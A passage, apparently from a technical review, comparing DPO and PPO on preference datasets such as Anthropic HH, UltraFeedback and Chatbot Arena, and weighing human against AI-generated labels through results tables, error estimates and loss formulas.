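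Rafailov and colleagues also tested a public model that others had trained on HH with PPO, but found no prompt or temperature that made it perform better than the original Pythia-2.8B. They therefore treated best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO, citing their Reddit results and the fact that both methods optimise the same reward.

The failure of one public model is poor evidence about PPO. Bai and colleagues had used reinforcement learning on their own comparisons, and crowd workers preferred the resulting models to the initial model. Workers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. This shows that reinforcement learning can work on this kind of data, but not how well PPO would have done with Pythia, because the final model was far larger and had learned from new comparisons collected during training.

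Best-of-128 is also a weak substitute for PPO because, as with the Reddit summaries, PPO can move much further from the starting model. The dialogue experiment therefore supports the claim that DPO matches best-of-128, but it doesn't show how DPO compares with PPO.

### GPT-4 as the judge of dialogue

GPT-4 was prompted to judge only which response was "more helpful", although annotators answered a different question when labeling harmlessness. In one test conversation, a user asks for J.B. Pritzker's home address. The dataset's chosen reply gives some background on him but no address, while DPO's model refuses and tells the user to stop. GPT-4 preferred the refusal because it respected privacy. That choice is defensible, but the refusal does not seem more helpful.

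GPT-4 could also get simple facts wrong. For the question "what is 7 plus 2", the dataset's chosen reply was "11". The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method" for memorising numbers. GPT-4 picked "11" and called it direct and accurate. Rafailov and colleagues printed this example and noted the error.

This mistake counted against DPO, so it doesn't suggest that the win rate was too high. The essay example does, because GPT-4 praised DPO's reply for its detail even though the reply wrongly states that African Americans were then the dominant ethnic group in the United States. A few hand-picked examples can't establish how often either kind of error occurred.

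The volunteers who checked GPT-4's judgments read only summaries, so the researchers had no human votes for choosing or testing the prompt they gave GPT-4 for judging dialogue.

### PPO beats DPO on the same data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, ran the missing comparison between PPO and DPO. They trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on HH with each method. They then had GPT-4 compare replies to 100 prompts, showing it each pair in both orders and recording a tie if its verdict changed with the order. People also compared replies from the PPO and DPO models, with four judges for each pair. The results are percentages.

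| Comparison | Judge | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO against chosen replies | GPT-4 | 55 | 21 | 24 |
| PPO against chosen replies | GPT-4 | 57 | 21 | 22 |
| DPO against SFT model | GPT-4 | 53 | 31 | 16 |
| PPO against SFT model | GPT-4 | 58 | 29 | 13 |
| PPO against DPO | GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO against DPO | People | 45 | 26 | 29 |

DPO clearly beat both the chosen replies and the SFT model. A different team using a larger model therefore confirmed the 2023 result, although GPT-4 judged the replies with the same prompt as in 2023.

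PPO's lead over DPO is less certain. GPT-4 favoured PPO by 12 points, but with 100 prompts the standard error is about 8 points. People favoured PPO by a slightly wider margin. A separate reward model that neither method had trained against also scored PPO higher, with averages of 0.532 for the SFT model, 0.611 for DPO and 0.718 for PPO. PPO therefore improved on the SFT model by more than twice as much as DPO did. Together, these results make it likely that PPO was better here.

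GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on 60% of the PPO–DPO comparisons. Verdicts assigned at random in the same proportions would agree about 35% of the time, so GPT-4 was a useful but rough guide to what people preferred in dialogue.

PPO's lead did not depend on elaborate tuning. Xu and colleagues found that large training batches and other refinements mattered a lot for programming tasks, but a plain version of PPO still scored 0.706 on HH. Changing DPO's $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.2 hardly affected its score. The comparison may have been unfair to DPO, because they kept the version of each PPO model that did best on validation data and describe no such selection for DPO. They trained DPO for two passes over the data, and its performance may have peaked before the end.

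They attribute DPO's weaker results to *distribution shift*, the difference between the responses in the dataset and those the model writes. Their theoretical argument resembles the three-response example from the Reddit work, in which probability moves to a response that nobody has judged. PPO can also learn a mistaken reward for such responses, but its drift penalty applies to whatever the model writes. In a toy simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one unjudged response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

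Their formal counterexample is less convincing because its reference model gives the unlabelled response a probability of exactly zero, which ordinary language models never do.

The experiments give the explanation more support. In *iterative DPO*, the model writes new replies, a reward model labels them, and DPO training continues on the new pairs. This raised the score on HH from 0.611 to 0.678 and closed about 60% of the gap to PPO. However, the extra labels came from AI, so the gain doesn't show what DPO could do with human labels alone.

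Xu and colleagues also trained DPO and PPO on only the first batch of helpfulness comparisons. DPO scored 0.544, barely above the SFT model, while PPO scored 0.602. The researchers suggest the smaller set covered too narrow a range of replies, but it also had only about a quarter as many comparisons, and the experiment can't separate these two possible causes.

A cleaner test used the Peking University safety data. With a reference model trained on unrelated instructions, DPO produced safe replies 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the reference model on safe replies from the dataset first raised this to 71.8%. PPO exceeded 99% with either reference model. Rafailov's team had similarly fine-tuned Pythia on the chosen HH replies, and the experiment suggests that this helped DPO considerably.

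### Results from 2026

Researchers still use HH to test new methods. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on the chosen replies, then compared several methods over three training runs each. GPT-5.2 judged the results against this fine-tuned model, and the Skywork reward model scored them separately.

| Method | Win rate against SFT model | Skywork score |
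|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | 84.3% | 6.6 |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 7.5 |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.8 |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.2 |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 10.4 |

Online DPO trains on new replies labelled by a reward model. GRPO is a newer reinforcement learning method that replaces PPO's critic by comparing several replies to the same prompt. Ultra-DPO, the paper's own method, keeps the DPO loss on human labels, but also has the model write new replies and scores them with DPO's implicit reward.

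DPO beat PPO by 3.4 points according to GPT-5.2, but PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 3 points across runs. DPO ranked last of the five on Skywork scores. The study confirms that DPO greatly improves on the SFT model, but it doesn't settle whether DPO or PPO is better on this dataset.

He and colleagues also found the over-optimisation seen on Reddit summaries. As the DPO model drifted from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell, while its accuracy at predicting human labels on new pairs kept improving. GRPO's win rate did not fall over the range they tested. Before DPO's win rate fell, it was higher than GRPO's for the same amount of drift.

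When the researchers trained on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of HH, accuracy on new human labels levelled off at about half the data, but win rates kept rising. A developer who watched only accuracy might stop collecting labels too early.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, starting with 12,000 helpfulness pairs. The ordinary version peaked in the second round and got worse in the third. Their own version, which builds each new reference model by averaging earlier models, beat the SFT model 68.4% of the time according to GPT-4.1-nano. These results are weak evidence about human preferences, because a reward model labelled the later rounds and the researchers deliberately flipped 10% of the labels.

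Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that a very small $\beta$ can leave a model almost where it started. A smaller $\beta$ should let the model drift further, but $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. The effect was clearest on HelpSteer3 and also appeared in a side experiment on HH with Mamba-2, a different kind of network. A low-$\beta$ run with little drift may therefore have trained too slowly.

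### Old replies and newer models

HH is a reasonable test of whether an algorithm can learn from inconsistent human choices. It is less useful for estimating how much DPO would improve a current chatbot, because the labels compare replies from models built in 2022 or earlier.

Before DPO, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate replies that are often short, evasive or wrong. Some of the gain behind DPO's 84% win rate may have come from undoing the damage from this training. A comparison with Alibaba's chat version of Qwen would have been more informative, since users could choose that model instead.

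The labels may also be least useful for comparing two good replies, the comparison that matters most for training current models. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate on such pairs, which are harder to judge and less common in the dataset. Current models would produce many more of them, with differences that the original workers rarely had to consider.

Anthropic's reward models could also favor answers that were well written but wrong. In one test written by Anthropic's researchers, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The assistant admits it doesn't know in one reply, and in the other gives a polished explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong explanation. They had trained on model-written replies that differed from this example, which may partly explain the failure. But the crowd workers who compared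 those replies seldom checked facts, so the reward models would not have learned to catch such errors from their choices. DPO learns from the same choices, so a stronger model trained on HH could learn to sound helpful without becoming more accurate.

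## One model trained on fourteen preference datasets

The Reddit and HH experiments show what DPO can learn from two collections of human choices, but other collections may have quite different effects. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared preference datasets by training the same model with the same recipe on each one.

They started with Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. They ran DPO on each dataset separately, making three passes over the pairs, and then scored every model on 11 benchmarks in six categories:

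- Factuality: MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects.
- Reasoning: GSM8K (school maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks).
- Coding: HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which run the model's programs against test cases.
- Truthfulness: TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods.
- Safety: ToxiGen, which counts toxic completions, and XSTest, which mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them and checks whether the model refuses the right ones.
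- Instruction following: IFEval, in which a program checks requirements such as a minimum length, and two versions of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges the answers.

The overall average weights each category equally. UltraFeedback counts as two of the fourteen datasets, one with pairs based on GPT-4's overall scores and the other with pairs based on the average of GPT-4's scores for separate aspects.

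| Training data | Pairs | Labels | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UltraFeedback (aspects) | 60,908 | AI | 52.8 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback (overall) | 60,908 | AI | 51.1 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | AI | 47.8 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| Anthropic HH | 158,530 | People | 45.4 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | People | 45.2 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
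| StackExchange | 500,000 | Web votes | 44.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | 7,563 | AI | 46.1 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | 12,859 | AI | 46.2 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 57.2 |
| AlpacaFarm (GPT-4) | 19,465 | AI | 46.3 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 56.9 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | Web votes | 45.6 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| PRM800K | 6,949 | Correct answers | 43.4 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 56.9 |
| *None (Tülu 2)* | – | – | 44.2 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
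| AlpacaFarm (human) | 9,686 | People | 44.5 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 20,465 | People | 50.8 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | 34,269 | People | 50.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |

Ivison and colleagues group PRM800K, a set of maths solutions, with the human data. But they made each pair from a correct solution and an incorrect one, so the labels record which solution was correct rather than which one somebody preferred.

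The three highest averages come from AI-labelled data, and the only three datasets that made the model worse overall are human-labelled. But two human-labelled datasets, HH and HelpSteer, scored higher than three AI-labelled ones: Capybara, Orca Pairs and AlpacaFarm with GPT-4's labels. Gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little without repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

Factuality scores hardly changed, with every model scoring between 54.7 and 55.7. DPO mostly changed how the model answered rather than its factual knowledge. Half of UltraFeedback's 4.2-point gain came from truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues had removed TruthfulQA's questions from UltraFeedback, so this improvement did not come from training on the test questions.

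### HelpSteer's small set of ratings

HelpSteer matched HH with about one-seventeenth as many pairs. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built the dataset by having a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model write four answers to each of 10,459 prompts. Many prompts contain a long text to summarise, rewrite or search for information. About 200 people in the United States rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

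Ivison and colleagues made preference pairs by averaging every rating except verbosity. Complexity therefore counted as much as helpfulness, although the correlation between the two was only 0.24. A response rated one point less helpful but two points more complex than another would be chosen if their other ratings were the same.

When Ivison and colleagues cut HH to 60,908 pairs, the average fell only from 58.1 to 57.8. Truthfulness dropped by 5.6 points, but small gains in the other categories made up for most of that.

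### Chatbot Arena and the fall in safety

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for one of two models' answers or declare a tie. Ivison and colleagues dropped the ties. They also dropped the longer conversations, where voters judge the whole exchange even though the two sides diverge after the first turn.

Training on Arena votes raised instruction following from 44.2 to about 51. This was by far the largest gain from human labels and close to UltraFeedback's. Reasoning also rose by more than two points. But safety fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes.

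The low averages depend heavily on the safety category. Across the other five categories, the model trained on the 2023 votes averages 52.2, compared with 49.8 for Tülu 2 and 51.1 for both HH and HelpSteer. Without safety, the 2023 Arena data would be the best human-labelled set in the comparison. The 2024 data would still do poorly, at 50.2, because coding fell from 45.1 to 37.7. Coding also fell to about 40 with SHP-2 and StackExchange, and it is unclear why.

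DPO may have either failed to learn what the voters wanted or learned it too well. Ivison and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suggest that Arena volunteers "generally prefer more toxic completions". The safety score is not enough to support that claim, because XSTest measures refusals. A model can lose many points by answering requests it should decline, even if it writes nothing hateful.

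The votes themselves are better evidence. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, labelled 3,500 Arena responses by hand and trained a classifier to recognise refusals in the rest. Across 49,938 single-turn comparisons, ordinary answers won 36% of the time, lost 33% and otherwise tied. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as a lack of live data, won 16% of the time.

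These are probably the same votes as in the 2024 training set, since removing the ties would leave roughly the 34,269 pairs that Ivison and colleagues used. Ethical refusals won 0.16 times as often as they lost, so without ties the refusal is the rejected response in about $1/1.16$, or 86%, of the pairs that contain one. DPO lowers the probability of refusing in those pairs, so we should expect the trained model to refuse less.

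People other than Arena voters also dislike refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues) studied 480 people and found that responses giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used chat logs to compare near-identical risky prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six cases showed no clear effect.

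Kireyev points out that Pasch's win rates are not adjusted for confounders. Models that refuse often may also lose votes because of other faults. This matters for explaining why people voted as they did, but much less for predicting what DPO will do, because the loss depends only on which response won.

Some evidence suggests that the fall in safety doesn't only reflect the voters' preferences, though. Pasch found that voters judged refusals less harshly when the prompt was clearly sensitive, for example when it involved something illegal. Models in the Arena also refused harmless requests, such as those for dark humour or help with cheating in video games. A model that learned to answer the harmless requests and still decline the dangerous ones would do well on XSTest, so the large fall in safety suggests that this model generalised too broadly. But the votes may have favoured compliance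 on dangerous prompts too, since voters could judge refusals less harshly there and still prefer an answer.

How far safety fell also depended on the training algorithm. On the same 2023 votes, PPO lowered safety by 12.4 points, about half as much as DPO's 24.5. Nobody asked Arena voters to compare the two models, so it's unclear whether PPO's result is closer to what they wanted or PPO learned less from their votes. Most likely, DPO moved safety in the direction voters preferred, but some of the size of the drop came from the algorithm.

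Human labels do not always lower safety. HH raised it to 93.1, probably because Anthropic had collected comparisons specifically about harm, and HelpSteer raised it slightly. AI labels might also have protected safety on the Arena prompts. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that LLM judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users do, so training on Arena pairs relabelled by such a judge would probably produce a model that refuses more.

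### AlpacaFarm's two sets of labels

AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, comes with one set of preferences from people and another from GPT-4. The model trained on the human set averaged 56.2, slightly below its starting point, and the one trained on the GPT-4 set averaged 56.9. The model trained on the GPT-4 set scored 1.5 to 1.8 points higher than the other on each of reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following, but 1.2 points lower on safety.

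The 0.7-point lead is very weak evidence that GPT-4's labels are better than human ones. The GPT-4 set has 19,465 pairs and the human set has 9,686, so with three passes over each, the model trained on GPT-4's labels also trained for about twice as long. The lead could easily come from the extra data. The benchmarks may also favour GPT-4's labels, because GPT-4 is the judge in two of the three tests of instruction following.

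### DPO and PPO on equal data

For five of the datasets, Ivison and colleagues also trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it for PPO, with prompts from the same dataset. They cut the larger sets to 60,908 pairs, so some of the DPO averages differ from those above.

| Training data | Labels | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StackExchange | Web votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
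| Chatbot Arena (2023) | People | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic HH | People | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | AI | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (aspects) | AI | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The average gap was about 0.6 points on the three human-labelled datasets, counting the web votes as human labels, and about 0.8 on the two AI-labelled ones. We would expect a larger gap on human labels if DPO had particular trouble with inconsistent human choices. These results show no sign that DPO is especially weak on human data, though five datasets are too few to rule out a modest difference.

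PPO's lead on the Arena votes came entirely from safety, and DPO was ahead by 0.9 points over the other five categories. Whether PPO did better on this dataset therefore depends on whether one wants the model to follow the voters or to keep refusing. Ivison and colleagues also report that PPO improves safety by 2.3 points on average, but this comes from the Arena result alone, and PPO was slightly worse than DPO on safety over the other four datasets combined.

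PPO's gains in reasoning and coding were more widespread, averaging 1.3 points for reasoning and 2.9 for coding. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to work through maths problems step by step, even without examples of this in the prompt, which may explain their better reasoning. DPO did better on truthfulness, by 2.5 points on average.

The near-tie on HH and the result from Xu and colleagues, where GPT-4 and people both preferred the PPO model's replies to the DPO model's, may both hold. Those judges compared replies to HH prompts, whereas most of the 11 benchmarks test skills that HH barely covers, so PPO could produce better dialogue without scoring higher on exams, maths or code.

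PPO also took much longer to train, at about three days on UltraFeedback plus ten hours for the reward model, compared with nine hours for DPO. For a developer with a small budget, PPO's average gain of 0.7 points may not justify the extra training time.

### Why the ranking doesn't isolate human labels

The datasets differ in their prompts, responses, labels and size, and any of these could explain UltraFeedback's lead. Ivison and colleagues explored some of these differences by training on parts of UltraFeedback. They sorted the models that wrote its responses into strong, middling and weak groups, and built a 10,000-prompt subset from each group's responses. Training on these subsets gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively, so responses from stronger models did not make better training data.

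Those averages are also about the same as HelpSteer's 58.0 from 9,270 pairs. At this size, UltraFeedback shows no clear advantage over human ratings. The comparison slightly disadvantages UltraFeedback, because limiting each subset to models of similar strength probably reduces the contrast between good and bad responses. Still, much of UltraFeedback's three-point lead over HelpSteer may come from its having more than six times as many pairs.

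Size cannot explain UltraFeedback's lead over HH, because the two datasets have the same number of pairs and HH scored 57.8. The prompts may be part of the reason. UltraFeedback subsets from different prompt sources averaged between 56.7 and 58.9, although they probably differed in size too. Each source's prompts did best in at least one category, so a varied mixture should help on a varied set of benchmarks. HH has a narrower range of prompts and older, weaker responses.

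Ivison and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preference judgments matters more than the quality of the responses. The subsets support the claim about responses, but GPT-4 labelled all of them, so they don't show how good human judgments are. The clearest evidence about labels comes from the two versions of UltraFeedback, where averaging GPT-4's scores for separate aspects did 0.7 points better than using its overall score. HelpSteer's human ratings were also averaged over aspects, which may have helped it compete with larger sets.

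Another problem is that none of the benchmarks records which answers people prefer. AlpacaEval comes closest, but it measures GPT-4's preferences. Its score can also rise while other abilities get worse. When Ivison and colleagues continued training their best PPO model for three passes, its score on the newer version of AlpacaEval kept improving, but its IFEval score peaked after half a pass and its GSM8K score after one. They therefore warn against relying only on benchmarks with an LLM judge.

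GPT-4 both labelled UltraFeedback and judged the results, but that can't fully explain UltraFeedback's success, because training on the Arena votes raised instruction following almost as much. Still, a dataset could teach a model to write answers people prefer and rank low here.

### Newer models

The results above come from one model family that is now several generations old. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, ran a similar comparison on eight newer open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They trained each with DPO on five datasets and tested it on 14 benchmarks. Here are the average gains over the eight starting models for the four datasets that are not limited to code:

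| Training data | Size | Average gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | 3.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | 1.9 |
| ORPO mixture | 44,218 pairs | 1.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 0.5 |

HelpSteer2 is the only one of these datasets with purely human ratings. It did worse than UltraFeedback on all eight models and slightly lowered the scores of two. But the gains follow the size of the datasets exactly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of human ratings from the effect of having few of them. The result is therefore not strong evidence for AI labels, even though it holds across all eight models.

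Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels with an independent reward model. It agreed with only 70–80% of the choices in each of the four datasets, so by this standard the human ratings were not unusually noisy. But the two responses in a HelpSteer2 pair tended to get similar scores, which gives DPO less contrast to learn from. A language model also rated about 35% of the prompts as average quality or worse.

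Their benchmarks measure human preferences even less directly than those of Ivison and colleagues. They cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and following checkable instructions, and none involves a person or a model comparing two chat replies. HelpSteer2's raters judged helpfulness, and a model could become more helpful in conversation without scoring much higher on these tests.

More recent work has moved further away from human labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to choose which two responses to label, using answers from 30 open models. A language model made all the judgments. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. This could save a lot of money if people did the labelling, but human disagreement might make the large gaps harder to predict.

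## The same answers labelled by people and by a language model

To compare labels from people and a language model more cleanly, researchers can have both label the same pairs, then train the same starting model on each set of labels. Comparing whole datasets can't show whether people or language models give better labels, and even AlpacaFarm's two sets of labels differ in size.

The two training runs then differ only where the labellers disagree. For one of those pairs, let $z$ be the DPO margin in favour of the answer that people chose. The loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$ with the human label and $-\log \sigma(-z)$ with the model's label. Since $\sigma(-z) = e^{-z}\sigma(z)$, the two losses differ by exactly $z$. Over $n$ pairs, with $D$ for the set on which the labellers disagree,

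$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{people}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in D} z_i$$

If the labellers disagree on a third of the pairs, the other two-thirds contribute the same loss to both runs. The two trained models should therefore be fairly similar, so we need a lot of test data to tell them apart.

### Zephyr trained on one set of Arena pairs

*The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) ran this test on 5,240 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site had voted on the pairs between April and June 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo had picked a winner for each. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with DPO on each set of labels. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, whose 80 two-turn questions GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, and averaged each score over four runs.

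Zephyr scored 6.75 before this training, 6.99 after training on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and 6.72 after training on human votes. Training on the human votes apparently didn't improve it.

GPT-4 might favour a model trained on a closely related model's choices. To check this, three of the company's own annotators compared 160 pairs of answers from the two models without knowing which model wrote which. By majority vote, the GPT-4-trained model won 63 comparisons and the human-trained model won 46, with 51 ties.

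This is weak evidence. If the two models were equally good, the 109 decided comparisons would be like coin tosses, and each model would be expected to win 54.5, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{109}/2 \approx 5.2$. The GPT-4-trained model won 63, which is 1.6 standard deviations above that. By an exact calculation, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 12.5% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the 160 answers come from only 80 conversations and the two answers in a conversation are related.

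The lead also depends on the amount of training data. With half of the pairs, the human-trained model scored 6.90 and the GPT-4-trained one 6.88. With a quarter, they scored 6.82 and 6.79. Under IPO, the human-trained model did better with the full dataset (5.48 against 5.13), although both models were much worse than the original Zephyr.

The scores so far used DPO's default $\beta$ of 0.1. Devanathan and colleagues also tried 11 values of $\beta$ on the human votes, and at 0.00625 the human-trained model reached 7.18, above the GPT-4-trained model's 6.99. They did not tune $\beta$ for the GPT-4 labels, so this doesn't show that human labels are better either. The 7.18 is also probably somewhat too high, because the researchers appear to have chosen the best of the 11 values by its test score.

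Using the same $\beta$ for both sets of labels isn't necessarily fair. At the default $\beta$, the training loss on the human votes fell to 0.031, which means the model typically gave the recorded choice a probability of about 97%. Votes by anonymous visitors are much less predictable than that, so the model had largely memorised them. With the tuned $\beta$, the loss ended at 0.219, or a probability of about 80%.

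One pair of sample answers also raises doubts about the grading. The question asks for the total cost of five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45, which is \$280. Both models got the subtotals right but added them up to \$270, yet GPT-4 gave the GPT-4-trained model's answer 6 points and the human-trained model's answer 4.

### Scores from meaningless labels

Devanathan and colleagues also trained on data in which they had swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of the pairs. They ran the same test on UltraFeedback (61,135 pairs) and on 100,000 pairs from SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes. The table gives the MT-Bench scores for DPO at the default $\beta$.

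| Share of labels flipped | Arena pairs, GPT-4 Turbo labels | Arena pairs, human labels | UltraFeedback | SHP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 6.99 | 6.72 | 7.23 | 6.44 |
| 5% | 6.96 | 6.76 | 6.87 | 6.45 |
| 25% | 7.01 | 6.73 | 6.69 | 6.27 |
| 50% | 7.08 | 6.70 | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| 75% | 6.98 | 6.58 | 5.93 | 5.66 |

On the Arena pairs, flipping a random half of the labels hardly changed the scores, even though the resulting labels carry no information about which answer anyone preferred. Even when three-quarters of GPT-4 Turbo's choices were reversed, the trained model scored as well as it did with the original labels.

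The 50% row undermines the main result more directly. Both Arena columns in that row should amount to the same pairs with random labels, but their scores differ by 0.38 points, more than the 0.27-point gap with the real labels. GPT-4 Turbo's better judgment can't explain a gap between two sets of random labels. Chance or some unreported difference between the two sets of runs could explain it, and either could also explain the 0.27-point gap.

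MT-Bench can detect bad labels in a larger dataset. On UltraFeedback, flipping half the labels lowered the score by 0.82 points and left the model worse than before training. The Arena set was probably too small, or the training too light, for the labels to matter much. A convincing version of the experiment would need people and a model to label the same answers in a dataset closer in size to UltraFeedback.

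### Sending the hard pairs to people

According to Lambert, later work found that the best results come from having people label a set of difficult pairs and a model label the rest. This could save a lot of money, since Lambert says a human preference label costs \$1 or more in 2026 and an AI label costs less than one cent.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the difficult pairs. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o chose than the one it rejected. The label is probably right if the chosen answer scores much higher, and the researchers flip it without human review if the chosen answer scores much lower. People label the pairs ranked just above the flipped ones, where the chosen answer scores only slightly higher, or lower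 by a smaller margin.

The reward model then trains again on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, leaving out many doubtful pairs. There are few human labels, so each one appears four times. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

The researchers trained reward models and also trained policies with DPO. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that they had fine-tuned on each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the DPO-trained model's responses with the fine-tuned model's on about 4,000 prompts per dataset. The win rates are percentages.

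| Labels used for DPO | HH | Reddit summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original human labels | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| Human labels, with 20–25% flipped by a reward model | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels on selected pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |

The first two rows also compare human and AI labels on the same answers. With 4,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The two kinds of label are therefore practically tied on Reddit summaries, and the small human lead on HH could be chance. The HH result is also hard to interpret because neither model clearly beat its starting point. Claude's instructions asked for replies "as concise as possible", which may have counted against DPO if DPO made the replies longer.

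RLTHF's advantage over people's labels should be treated with more caution. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues took the labels for the difficult pairs from the existing datasets instead of hiring people to label them. A reward model trained on the original human labels had already flipped every label that differed from its prediction, 25% of the labels in HH and 20% in the Reddit data. The "human" labels in their experiment are therefore ones that a reward model can easily predict.

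Real people would disagree most on the difficult pairs, so many of the expensive human labels would go to pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. RLTHF raised a reward model's agreement with the cleaned labels from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the Reddit data. No method could reach such figures on the original labels, since even Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own workers only 63% of the time.

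The comparison with random human labels is also not quite fair, because RLTHF relabelled the entire dataset with its reward model, while the random version kept GPT-4o's labels for the pairs that people hadn't labelled. A more informative experiment measured the accuracy of the reward models. Without human labels, accuracy on HH was still about 75% after five rounds of retraining. Adding human labels on difficult pairs hardly helped on its own, but also repeating those labels and leaving out doubtful pairs raised accuracy to 87.7%. So a few well-chosen human labels can help a lot, but not if thousands of mistaken AI labels outweigh them.

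### Correcting a biased judge with a human sample

Another approach keeps the AI labels and uses a human-labelled sample to estimate how wrong they are. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer of two summaries in 80% of 10,000 pairs. On a separate sample of 500 pairs, the judge picks the longer one 78% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The judge's rate is 18 percentage points too high on the sample, so the best estimate of how often people would pick the longer summary in the large set is 62%. Survey statisticians have used this kind of correction for decades.

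Xia and colleagues apply it to the DPO loss. In their method, Debiased DPO (DB-DPO), the judge labels a large set of $N$ pairs and also a smaller set of $n$ pairs that people have labelled. The difference between the two losses on the smaller set estimates the judge's bias, and DB-DPO subtracts it from the loss on the large set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DB}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(\ell_i^{\text{AI}} - \ell_i^{\text{people}}\big)$$

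Here $\ell_i^{\text{AI}}$ is the DPO loss for pair $i$ with the judge's label, and $\ell_i^{\text{people}}$ is the loss with the human label. The bracket is zero when the labels agree and equals the margin $z_i$ when they don't.

The weight $w_i$ adjusts for differences between the sources of the AI-labelled and human-labelled answers. It is the probability that the source of the AI-labelled answers would produce pair $i$, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labelled answers would. If the first source is three times as likely to produce the pair, the weight is 3. If both sets come from the same source, every weight is 1.

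The correction term $-w_i z_i/n$ keeps falling as a pair's margin grows, whereas DPO's ordinary loss levels off. A network that can memorise single pairs could therefore keep lowering the loss by raising the margins on pairs where people and the judge disagree. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards. In the experiments, a single pass over the data and limits on the weights probably curbed it.

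Under further technical conditions, Xia and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward, compared with the best policy, grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\, e_w$$

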